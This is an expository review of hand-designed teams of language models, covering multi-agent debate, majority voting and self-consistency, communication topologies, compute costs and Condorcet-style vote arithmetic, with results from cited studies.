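# Hand-designed teams of language models: debate, ensembles, personas, team selection, and their limits

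## How a team of language models is put together

A large language model is a program that continues text, producing its reply to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs. Replies from different developers' models differ even more. Since 2023, researchers have tried to use this variation by combining several calls to one model, or calls to several models, into a team. One instance might draft an answer while another checks it for mistakes, or five might answer separately while a simple rule selects the most common answer.

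In this literature, an agent is a running instance of a language model with its own instructions and conversation history. It may have tools, such as web search or code execution. A team, which most papers call a multi-agent system, is two or more agents that work on the same task and combine their outputs using a decision rule. In a hand-designed team, a person chooses the roles, which agents message each other, and the decision rule in advance, and the team runs the same way on every task.

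The first such designs came within about a year. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) lists CAMEL, AgentVerse, MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen and a debate scheme as early examples. In CAMEL, a simulated user talks to a simulated assistant, and both are made from one model. ChatDev copies the division of labour in a software company. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the debate scheme in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In it, copies of one model read each other's answers and revise their own. The idea came from Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, which explains intelligence as the joint product of many simple processes. Much of the other inspiration came from human groups. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present their system, DyLAN, in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, and motivate it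 with a medical consultation from which doctors drop out as the case narrows.

### The parts every scheme shares

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they share, such as a website or a folder of code. C is the communication topology, or who receives whose messages. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how the system combines outputs, whether a coordinating agent may overrule the others, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when work stops. If A has one member, S is a single-agent system.

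Each agent runs a loop. The model reads the agent's history and chooses an action, such as a search query. The environment returns an observation, and the system appends both to the history. A single agent may reason at length, call tools and criticise its own drafts, and it is still a single agent as long as all of this happens in one continuous history. In a team, each agent has its own history, and agents share findings only through messages. These are usually shorter than the work behind them, so some detail is lost. Kim and colleagues call this loss, together with the effort of coordinating the agents, a coordination tax.

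Agents differ in their prompts, models or tools. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates homogeneous teams, whose members all run on the same model, from heterogeneous ones, which mix models or give members different tools or information. In a homogeneous team, a "tester" differs from a "programmer" almost entirely because of its prompt. The survey also distinguishes static roles, written before the task begins, from dynamic ones, which the system assigns while it runs.

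Ω covers many decisions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists them: who has authority over each decision, whether agents act in turn or all at once, how their outputs combine, when to stop, and what to do if an agent times out or returns something unreadable. Handling these failures matters more than in ordinary software, because agents exchange natural language and nothing guarantees that a message arrives in the expected form. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov observe that designers usually leave failure handling implicit.

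A round is one pass in which every agent reads the others' latest answers and writes a new one. The aggregation rule turns the final set of answers into one. It can take the most common answer to a multiple-choice question, or the mean or median of a set of probabilities. Another model can also act as a judge and pick one answer, or read them all and write a new one. Averaging lets independent errors cancel, while a judge that picks a single answer may pick the outlier.

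Stopping rules are often crude, such as finishing after two rounds. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also tested a team that forecasts the probability of an event and stops when its members' forecasts are within 0.05 of each other, or after three rounds. DyLAN stops once more than two thirds of the agents in a round agree. Liu and colleagues borrowed that threshold from the theory of fault-tolerant computer networks, where 3p + 1 machines are needed to tolerate p faulty ones. The analogy is loose because faulty machines in that theory may fail in any way, whereas copies of a language model tend to fail together.

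### Four topologies

Kim and colleagues compare four patterns, and most hand-designed teams resemble one of them.

In an independent team, every agent receives the task, works alone and sends its answer to an aggregator. A centralized team is arranged as a star, with an orchestrator in the middle that hands out subtasks, checks the results and may send out another round. A decentralized team has no centre, and every agent sends its answer to every other. This takes n(n − 1) one-way links for n agents, or 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. A hybrid team keeps the star and adds some links between the outer agents, so that two specialists can communicate without going through the orchestrator.

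Papers sometimes use the same name for different team designs. Kim and colleagues' independent team joins the agents' outputs end to end, with no vote or comparison, so its scores don't test majority voting. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) also has an independent topology, but it uses a mechanical rule to combine the outputs of three agents. That paper's centralized topology has three specialists that each send one message to a summarizer, which sends nothing back. A result about "centralized teams" from one of these papers may not apply to the other.

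A team can also be arranged as a pipeline, in which each agent works on the previous agent's output. For example, one agent gathers facts, the next analyses them and a third writes the forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists six arrangements that recur in research and in products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and notes that deployed systems typically combine two or three.

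For schemes with rounds, it helps to unroll the graph in time, as Liu and colleagues do. Each round becomes a layer with one node per agent, and arrows run from each layer to the next. If three agents each read every answer from the previous round, including their own, the graph has three nodes per layer and nine arrows from each layer to the next. Dropping an agent after the first round means deleting its node from the later layers. The same kind of graph can therefore represent a debate, a pipeline or a team that shrinks as it works.

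The four kinds of hand-designed team that have drawn most study fit the frame as follows.

| Scheme | Usual topology | What a person fixes | What varies with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decentralized | Number of agents, prompts, who reads whom, limit on rounds | The arguments exchanged and, with early stopping, the number of rounds |
| Ranking and fusion | Independent, with a model as aggregator | The pool of models, the ranking method, the fusing model | Which answers rank highest and go into the final text |
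| Personas | One record for all personas, or any topology with one agent each | The identities, or the instruction to invent them | The identities, where the model invents them |
| Team selection | Layered, with members removed | The candidates, the scoring rule, the size of the team | Which agents stay, chosen per task or per question |

None of these schemes is wholly rigid, since even a plain debate produces different messages on each question. But the procedure stays the same, and a procedure that suits arithmetic may not suit a search through company filings.

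### What a team has to beat

The simplest baseline is a single call, in which the model receives a question and returns an answer. A better one asks the model to reason step by step, which researchers call chain of thought. The original chain-of-thought prompts contained a few worked examples, and the model imitated their style before giving its answer. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without such prompting. Qi and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that learned through trial and reward to check its own work and backtrack. A single call to a current model therefore does much of what early teams needed several calls to do.

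Self-reflection adds a second step, in which the same agent criticises its first answer and rewrites it. Du and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT in 2023 and found that it did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.1% on arithmetic, but fell from 77.0% to 75.0% on grade-school word problems and from 63.9% to 57.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The margins of error were between 4 and 5 points, so only the drop on MMLU is even modest evidence of a real effect.

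Majority voting over repeated samples is the most important baseline. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for language models as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many solutions instead of taking the most likely continuation, and then counted only the final answers. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to its text gave about the same accuracy (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

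Self-consistency is a borderline case between a single agent and a team. It uses one model and one prompt, but its samples count as independent agents under S = (A, E, C, Ω). This makes it a demanding baseline for more elaborate teams. A debate among three agents, for example, starts with three independent answers, which could be put to a majority vote without any debate.

The gains from self-consistency have shrunk as models improved. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled up to 15 answers per question from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6%, using about 15 times the tokens. The smaller Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, using about 20 times the tokens. The study is small, and it used a second model to choose the most consistent answer,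 whereas Wang and colleagues counted how often each answer appeared. Loo concludes that the method has become wasteful. That is right in terms of points gained per token, but the rise from 98% to 99.6% also removed four fifths of the remaining errors. The gain may therefore be small more because the benchmark left little room for improvement than because the method no longer helps.

One remedy is to stop sampling early. As *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes them, the standard version fixes the number of samples in advance, while the adaptive version draws them one by one until the answers agree sufficiently, so easy questions use few samples. According to Loo, the original adaptive method cut the number of samples by up to 7.9 times and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

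### The arithmetic of a vote

An example shows why counting answers can help. Five agents vote on a question with two possible answers. Each agent is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The vote is right if at least three agents are.

The chance that three particular agents are right and the other two wrong is 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.03456. There are ten ways to choose the three, which gives 0.3456. Four can be right in five ways, and 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 is 0.2592. All five are right with probability 0.6⁵, or 0.0778. The sum is 0.6826, so five agents who are each right 60% of the time vote correctly 68.3% of the time. For any odd number n of agents with individual accuracy p, the general form is

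P(vote correct) = Σ (n choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If p is 40% instead of 60%, the same sum gives 31.7%. A vote amplifies whatever the agents lean towards, so if they lean towards the wrong answer, adding votes makes the error more likely. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majorities. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) lists its assumptions: two options, and voters who are equally competent, decide independently, and are each more likely to be right than wrong.

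Real sets of questions mix both cases. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) showed that accuracy on such a mixture can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, again with two options. One call averages 62.5%, three votes 64.6%, five 64.5% and nine 63.0%. With still more votes, accuracy falls towards 50%, because the majority becomes right on nearly every easy question and wrong on nearly every hard one. Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern with GPT-3.5 on real questions, including 500 claims for fact-checking. The best number of votes depends on the mixture, and they estimate it from a small sample of questions.

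A newer paper, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), measures the effect of voting on hard questions separately. It had models decide whether a coding agent's work met a written requirement, and repeated each judgement nine times. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, most of the nine judgements were wrong on 19.8% of the requirements. On those, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five and 2.4% with seven. With nine votes it was zero, which follows from how the group was defined. The model's overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. Five other models gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points, so voting usually helped a little.

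With more than two options, agents don't need to be right more than half the time for voting to help. The correct answer only has to be the most frequent one. Suppose there are four options, and each agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers. If ties are broken at random, a vote among five such agents is right 50.9% of the time, compared with 31.7% when there are only two options. Voting hurts when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. In one of Chen and colleagues' fact-checking examples, single calls gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough votes the wrong verdict would win. In another, 67% of calls were right, so more votes could only help.

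The assumption that agents err independently is the one most likely to fail. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time, and that they all give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the rest. A majority vote is then right 60% of the time on the first half and 68.3% on the second. Its overall accuracy is 64.1%, so the gain over a single agent is half what full independence would give. Copies of one model are likely to agree in this way because they share all their training. Mixing models does not guarantee independence either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, while independent errors would have given about 94%.

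### Questions with answers, and tasks with feedback

This arithmetic works only if there are answers to count. Wang and colleagues note that self-consistency applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set. Two correct repairs to a program will rarely match line for line, so a simple count would treat them as disagreement.

Kim and colleagues distinguish more broadly between static and agentic tasks. In a static task, such as a question from GSM8K or MMLU, the prompt contains everything needed and one pass can solve it. An agentic task requires a series of actions, such as finding a bug in an unfamiliar codebase, changing the code and rerunning the tests. Later actions depend on earlier observations, part of the relevant information starts out hidden, and the agent has to revise its plan as it learns. They define a task as agentic if the best interactive strategy beats the best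 single pass by more than some chosen fraction of the interactive score. If interaction solves 50% of the cases and a single pass solves 10%, the gap is 0.8 of the interactive score. A task's classification can change as models improve, because a task that now takes many steps may later be solvable in one pass.

On a static question, one agent's wrong answer doesn't affect the other agents, and they can outvote it. In an agentic task, an early mistake may change the files or the plan that all the agents then work from. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers had evaluated teams mostly on static tasks, which makes that evidence a weak guide to how a team will do at agentic work such as software maintenance.

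### Counting the cost

A team nearly always makes more than one model call, and extra calls can raise accuracy without teamwork, as with self-consistency. So unless a comparison accounts for compute, we can't tell whether a team is more accurate because of its design or because it used more compute.

Calls are the easiest thing to count. If three agents each make one call per round, an independent team makes three calls before aggregation and a two-round debate makes six. A two-round centralized team makes about eight, because the orchestrator also makes one per round. Liu and colleagues report the number of calls alongside accuracy. On a code-writing test with GPT-3.5, a single call solved 73.2% of the problems. AgentVerse solved 75.0% with 22.5 calls on average, and CAMEL solved 69.5% with 12.

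The number of tokens can grow faster than the number of calls, because agents read one another's output. If five agents each write 500 tokens and then read what the other four wrote, that exchange adds 10,000 input tokens. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five designs on 100 questions from a prediction market, using the same model, tools and prompt template for each. Their three-stage pipeline used about 3.6 times as many tokens as an independent ensemble, and their orchestrator with specialists used about 3.2 times as many.

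Independent agents can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one. Rounds and pipeline stages have to run one after another, which adds to the wait. Forty parallel samples may therefore return sooner than a three-round debate among three agents, even though they use far more compute.

Researchers have handled differences in computation between designs in two ways. Kim and colleagues compared teams and single agents on an equal budget by fixing the total number of steps, so that each member of a team received fewer and the single agent proportionally more. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared designs as they are meant to run, fixing only the length of each call and letting total usage vary. They argued that a pipeline cut down to an ensemble's budget is no longer the design anyone would use, and they reported each design's cost alongside its accuracy.

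## Debate between copies of a model

Later papers usually treat Du and colleagues' debate scheme as the standard one. All of its agents run on the same model, and none has a special role. They try to reach an answer together, and no human takes part. An older proposal in AI safety, also called debate, has AI agents argue before a human judge.

### The procedure

The system sends the same question to every agent in a separate conversation, and each one answers without seeing the others' work. The system then pastes the other agents' full replies, including their reasoning, into each agent's conversation and asks for an updated answer. It repeats this step with the updated replies for a fixed number of rounds. The agents usually agree by the end. If they don't, the system usually takes a majority vote, as described in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du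 and colleagues, 2024).

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two agents and a word problem about counting the gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems.

Agent 2 solves this immediately. Agent 1 calls the number of rubies x but subtracts 35 in the wrong place, writing the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35), which makes the total 3x + 105. It tries a few values, settles on x = 40 without justification, and answers 225.

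In round 2, after reading the other solution, agent 1 accepts that there are 140 rubies. But it keeps part of its mistake and subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 245. Its new total is 175 + 140 + 245 = 560. Agent 2 repeats 595. In round 3, agent 1 drops its calculation and agrees on 595.

A vote would have left these two agents tied. The debate broke the tie correctly, but only after two revisions. The example counts the separate answers as round 1, so a two-round debate would have ended with the agents still disagreeing, at 560 and 595. Agent 1's last reply contains no new arithmetic, only a statement of agreement with the other agent. Agent 1 may have corrected its reasoning, or it may just have adopted the other agent's answer, which never changed.

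### Why stubborn agents did better

The wording of the prompt that asks agents to update their answers affects how quickly they abandon their own. Du and colleagues compared two prompts, named for the length of the debates they produce. The "short" prompt asks for a new response "based off the opinion of other agents", while the "long" prompt tells the agent to use that opinion "as additional advice". Agents given the long prompt held on to their own solutions for longer, took more rounds to agree, and reached more accurate final answers.

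A likely reason is that debate stops being useful once the agents agree. Li and colleagues observed that when all agents give the same answer, they hardly ever change it. Agents that give way quickly may therefore settle on a wrong answer before any of them has checked it, while stubborn agents have more rounds to find the mistake. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable" overall and suspected that training on instructions and human feedback was the cause.

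How easily an agent changed its answer also depended on the question. Copies that initially stated different facts quickly agreed on one answer, but when all the copies stated the same fact from the start, Du and colleagues found it very hard to persuade any of them to change it. When asked directly, the model reported high confidence even in facts its copies disagreed on. Du and colleagues suggest that ease of persuasion might measure a model's confidence better than its stated confidence does.

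### The 2023 results

Du and colleagues ran their main tests with three agents and two rounds, using an early 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. Most tasks had about 100 questions. The figures below are percentages, except for chess move quality, which is a score from the chess engine Stockfish.

| Task | Single agent | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
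| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Chess, quality of the next move | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 ± 2.2 | not tested | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8 | not tested | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Chess, validity of a move | 29.3 ± 2.6 | not tested | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

The arithmetic questions were sums and products of six random numbers, such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. Debate beat voting on these questions by almost 13 points, far more than the stated errors. On grade-school maths it won by 4 points, or four problems in 100, which is within the stated errors. Debate also used twice as many model calls as voting.

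Du and colleagues did not include a voting baseline for the last three tasks, which test factual accuracy, because individual responses were hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but MMLU answers are single letters, which are easy to count. The rise from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU may therefore come partly from having three answers instead of one. Later studies compared debate directly with voting, some with equal token budgets.

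To score the biographies, ChatGPT checked each one against a list of known facts and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each fact. The score ignored the uncertain answers. Agents in a debate tend to drop facts they disagree on, so a biography could score higher by leaving out a doubtful claim, without containing any more correct ones. Du and colleagues also note that the check misses false statements about anything not on the list.

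On arithmetic, accuracy rose as Du and colleagues added agents to a two-round debate. When three agents debated for longer, it rose up to the fourth round and then levelled off. With five or more agents, the combined replies were too long for the model to read, so ChatGPT summarized them first. Using summaries also gave higher accuracy than pasting in the full replies.

### Answers gained and lost

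A debate can produce an answer that none of the agents gave at first, which a vote cannot do. Du and colleagues report many cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the debate ended with the right one. In one case, from a small trial that paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard, the models had to work out how long it takes Carla to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes.

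ChatGPT first answered 120 because it counted only the remaining 60% of the file after the restart. Bard answered 100, but its working included the 100 minutes that a full download takes. ChatGPT then replaced its 60 minutes with 100 and reached the correct answer, 160. On the 20 maths problems in this trial, ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the pair solved 17. Du and colleagues don't report how often all the agents began wrong and ended right in the main tests, so it is unclear how much of debate's gain comes from such cases.

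A debate can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In one of the failures shown by Du and colleagues, five workers have an order for 400 toys and are 20 short after ten hours. Four of them together make 20 toys an hour, so the fifth makes 18. Agent 2 found this in the second round. In the third, agent 1 set up the right equation, 20 + x = 38, but solved it as 18/5 = 3.6. Agent 2 then changed its answer from 18 to 3.6.

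Newer models still have trouble breaking away from a wrong majority. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had teams solve logic puzzles in which some characters lie, and discuss the characters one at a time. Agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that began a discussion in a wrong majority ended it with the right answer 34.4% of the time. For the smaller Flash-Lite, the figure was as low as 3.6%. These reversals were rare, but they improved a team's final accuracy more than any other change of position.

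### Opposed debaters and a judge

In the standard debate, agents disagree only if their first answers differ. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) make disagreement part of the design in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. Their scheme is meant to address a weakness of self-reflection that they call degeneration of thought. Once a model is confident in an answer, it produces no new ideas when it reviews that answer, even if the answer is wrong. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a test suite for debate methods, classes their scheme as conflict-driven and the standard one as collaborative.

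Two debaters speak in a fixed order, and both see the whole exchange so far. The affirmative side answers first. The negative side's prompt contains the sentence "You disagree with the affirmative side's points" and a request for reasons and an answer. After each round, a language model acting as judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If the judge decides it has, the debate stops. Otherwise the debaters continue, for at most three rounds, after which the judge picks a final answer from the transcript.

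Liang and colleagues tested debate on 200 maths questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3, and the task is to find her average speed. The affirmative side averaged the two speeds and answered 2. The negative side objected that average speed is total distance divided by total time, which gives 1.5, and the judge agreed. Across all 200 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate. The debates generated about two and a half times as many tokens as a single chain of thought.

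Moderate disagreement worked best when Liang and colleagues tested debate on translating ambiguous Chinese sentences. The default prompt told debaters that they need not fully agree, because the aim was to find the correct answer. Translation quality fell when a stricter prompt required them to disagree on every point. The researchers suspect that the debate then becomes a contest to win. Adding debaters also lowered quality, with human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 falling from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.49 with four. The researchers attribute this drop to longer transcripts, in which debaters lost track of each other's views.

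The judge may introduce its own errors. With GPT-4 in all three roles, it chose the negative side's answer 124 times and the affirmative side's 67 times. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the negative side correcting the affirmative side's mistakes. But the negative side speaks last, and *CRAwDAD* (2025), which applies debate to questions about cause and effect, cites evidence that judges favour the final speaker. The two explanations are hard to separate because the speaking order is fixed.

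When GPT-4 judged a debate between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it preferred GPT-4's answers whichever side GPT-4 took. Liang and colleagues interpret this as bias towards the judge's own model, though GPT-4 may have given better answers. *CRAwDAD* avoids these problems by having no judge. One of its two models, chosen at random, goes first. Either model may change its answer, and the debate ends when they agree.

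### Fewer links, or one agent in the middle

To cut the cost of all this reading, Li and colleagues removed some of the links between agents. They measured how connected a team is by its density, the share of possible links that it uses:

D = 2|E| / (|V| × (|V| − 1)),

where |V| is the number of agents and |E| the number of two-way links. Six fully connected agents have 15 links and a density of 1. If the same agents form a ring and read only their two neighbours, they have 6 links and a density of 0.4.

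On 100 algebra problems from the MATH benchmark, six GPT-3.5 agents scored 64.0% when fully connected and 66.0% in a ring, which used 41.5% fewer input tokens. Li and colleagues reused the same first-round answers in every arrangement, so lucky first answers can't explain the difference. But the two arrangements with intermediate numbers of connections scored 67.5% and 63.0%, so accuracy didn't rise steadily as connections were removed. The results are stronger evidence that a ring reduces token use than that it improves accuracy.

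Li and colleagues offer two reasons why agents lose so little by reading less. They gave a single agent different mixtures of right and wrong solutions to three maths problems. Reading more solutions helped on easy problems, where most were right, but made the agent more likely to go wrong on hard problems, where most were wrong. The second reason is that sparse debates took longer to reach agreement, as debates with stubborn prompts did.

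When the agents run on different models, each model's position in the communication network matters. Li and colleagues put one GPT-3.5 agent in a team with five weaker Mistral 7B agents and asked them which of two replies was less harmful. The team agreed with human raters 67.0% of the time when GPT-3.5 was linked to all the other agents, and 65.8% when it was linked to only one.

Later systems choose the links more carefully. CortexDebate connects agents to the peers it estimates to be most useful, and AgentPrune removes redundant messages. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) questions whether these methods are necessary and reports that random links to distinct peers already make sparse debate more cost-efficient.

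In another arrangement, a central agent reads the others' answers in each round and writes the updated answer itself. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this arrangement with fully connected and sparse debate, using five agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After two rounds of revision, the central arrangement averaged 65.5% over seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for fully connected debate and 73.3% for sparse debate.

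Much of the gap came from arithmetic, where the central arrangement scored 43.0% and a single agent scored 81.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the central arrangement matched the fully connected debate at 85.7%. A central agent that merges answers badly can undo all the other agents' correct work, which may have happened in arithmetic.

### Different models at a round table

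Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) uses three different models, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, in a "round table" discussion. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the next round, each model receives all the answers and confidences, with the explanations grouped by answer.

The prompt also contains questions that another model in the discussion first got wrong, then got right after reading a human explanation. The paper calls these convincing samples, and they are meant to show each model what kind of argument changes the others' answers. The discussion ends when all three models agree, or after three rounds.

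The team's answer comes from a weighted vote:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ f(pᵢ) × 1(aᵢ = a).

Here aᵢ is model i's answer, pᵢ is its stated confidence, and f is a fixed function that recalibrates that confidence. The team's answer is the one with the largest total weight. If two models answer "yes" with weights of 0.3 each and the third answers "no" with a weight of 0.8, the team's answer is "no".

ReConcile scored 79.0% on 100 questions from StrategyQA, which have yes-or-no answers and require unstated intermediate steps. The best standard debate, among three copies of Claude 2, scored 71.3%. Chen, Saha and Bansal then removed one component of ReConcile at a time. Accuracy fell to 72.2% with three copies of ChatGPT in place of the three models, to 74.5% without the convincing samples, and to 77.7% without any use of confidence.

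Most of the advantage therefore came from mixing models, although part of the fall to 72.2% may come from losing Claude 2, the strongest of the three on its own. The effect of confidence was within the margin of error, and Wu and colleagues also found no significant effect when they let newer models see each other's confidence. Discussion seemed to help at the round table. A weighted vote on the models' first answers scored 74.3%, and two rounds of discussion raised that to 79.0%.

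### Debate among evaluators

Copies of a model can also debate to judge text rather than to answer questions. In *ChatEval* (2023), Chan, Chen and colleagues have several agents act as referees and compare two chatbots' replies to an open-ended question. Each referee has a different role, and they discuss the replies without having to agree. The system then takes a majority vote, or averages the scores if the referees give numbers.

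The main test covered 80 questions and measured how often the team's verdict matched the majority verdict of three human annotators. For ChatGPT, discussion raised the match rate from 53.8% to 60.0%, a gain of five questions. For GPT-4, it raised the rate from 61.3% to 63.8%, a gain of two. Individual annotators matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average.

ChatGPT referees matched the humans on 60% of questions when they spoke in turn, each reading what had come before. When they all spoke at once, they matched the humans on 55%, with or without an extra agent to summarize each round. Roles also mattered. When all the referees had the same role description, they matched the humans on 53.8% of questions, no better than a single agent. Chan and colleagues had turned off the randomness in the model's output, so referees with identical prompts had little to disagree about.

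## What debate adds to a majority vote

Debate helps only if a vote taken after it beats a vote on the same agents' first answers. Choi and colleagues compared the two using five agents on seven benchmarks, with debates of two, three and five rounds, and the vote on first answers scored higher on average.

### Voting before and after the discussion

They tested two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. A single Qwen agent averaged 72.0% over the seven benchmarks, the best debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. For Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The comparison favors debate, because the "best debate" is the best of nine combinations of topology and length, chosen after the results were known. Debate also gets more compute. A two-round debate in which everyone revises takes 15 calls, since the initial answers don't count as a round, while the vote takes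 five.

The table shows Qwen's accuracy in percent. Each debate had two rounds. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most likely continuation of a short passage, and in HH-RLHF it is to choose the more helpful and less harmful of two chatbot replies.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Vote | Fully connected debate | Sparse debate | Central agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 43.0 |
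| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 73.0 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.0 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 85.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 46.7 |

With Qwen, the vote's lead came from the two maths benchmarks. On the other five, the fully connected debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote's lead was broader, as it beat all nine debate settings on five of the seven benchmarks, including medicine and CommonsenseQA.

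The best topology also changed from one benchmark to the next. With Qwen, the central-agent arrangement did badly at arithmetic but had the joint best score of all nine settings on professional medicine, at 81.6%. It beat fully connected debate there by three questions out of 272. With Llama, it was the worst arrangement on medicine, and its accuracy fell from 69.5% after two rounds to 58.5% after five. Longer debates rarely helped elsewhere. Qwen's average in fully connected debate fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

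The gap between voting and debate nearly closed with stronger models. On GSM8K, five copies of the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% by voting and 94.0% in their best debate. Three GPT-4 agents scored one point higher with voting than with debate on arithmetic, but 0.7 points higher with debate on CommonsenseQA.

Earlier studies found that debate beat voting, perhaps partly because of how they extracted answers from the agents' replies. Du and colleagues used rules to pick the final answer out of free text, and such rules can miss a correct answer. Choi and colleagues instead told each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, then scored Qwen on GSM8K both ways. Debate scored higher than voting with the older rules (75.3% against 67.0%) but lower with the fixed format (88.7% against 94.0%). Agents that read one another's replies may also copy a layout that the rules can handle, which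 would raise the score without improving their arithmetic.

### Debate as a fair game

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which discussion leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. Each agent holds a belief α = (α₁, …, α_K), a list of positive numbers with one entry for each possible answer. To reply, it first draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those parameters, a standard distribution over probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws an answer from that set. Taken together, the two draws produce answer k with probability

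αₖ / (α₁ + … + α_K).

If the first answer is correct, an agent with belief (3, 2) is therefore right 60% of the time. An agent with belief (30, 20) is also right 60% of the time, but its belief is firmer, because a few new observations barely change it.

After reading the others, the agent adds 1 to the matching entry for each answer it sees, including its own. This is how Bayes' rule updates a Dirichlet belief when the observations are counts. Suppose the agent's entries add up to S and it gives the right answer with probability p, so that its first entry is pS. It reads n answers, each of which is also right with probability p, and on average np of them are right. Its expected belief in the right answer after the round is

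(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

An agent's belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round of debate equals its present value. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring may not, because after one round they have seen different answers.

The theorem concerns each agent's accuracy, and the team's vote can behave differently. If five agents each hold the belief (3, 2) on a two-option question, an immediate vote is right 68.3% of the time, as for any five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time. After one round of debate, every agent has added the same five answers to its belief, so the accuracy of the next vote depends on how many of those answers were right.

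| Right first answers | Chance of this | Every agent's new belief | Each agent right | New vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 30% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 60% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 70% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 80% | 94.2% |

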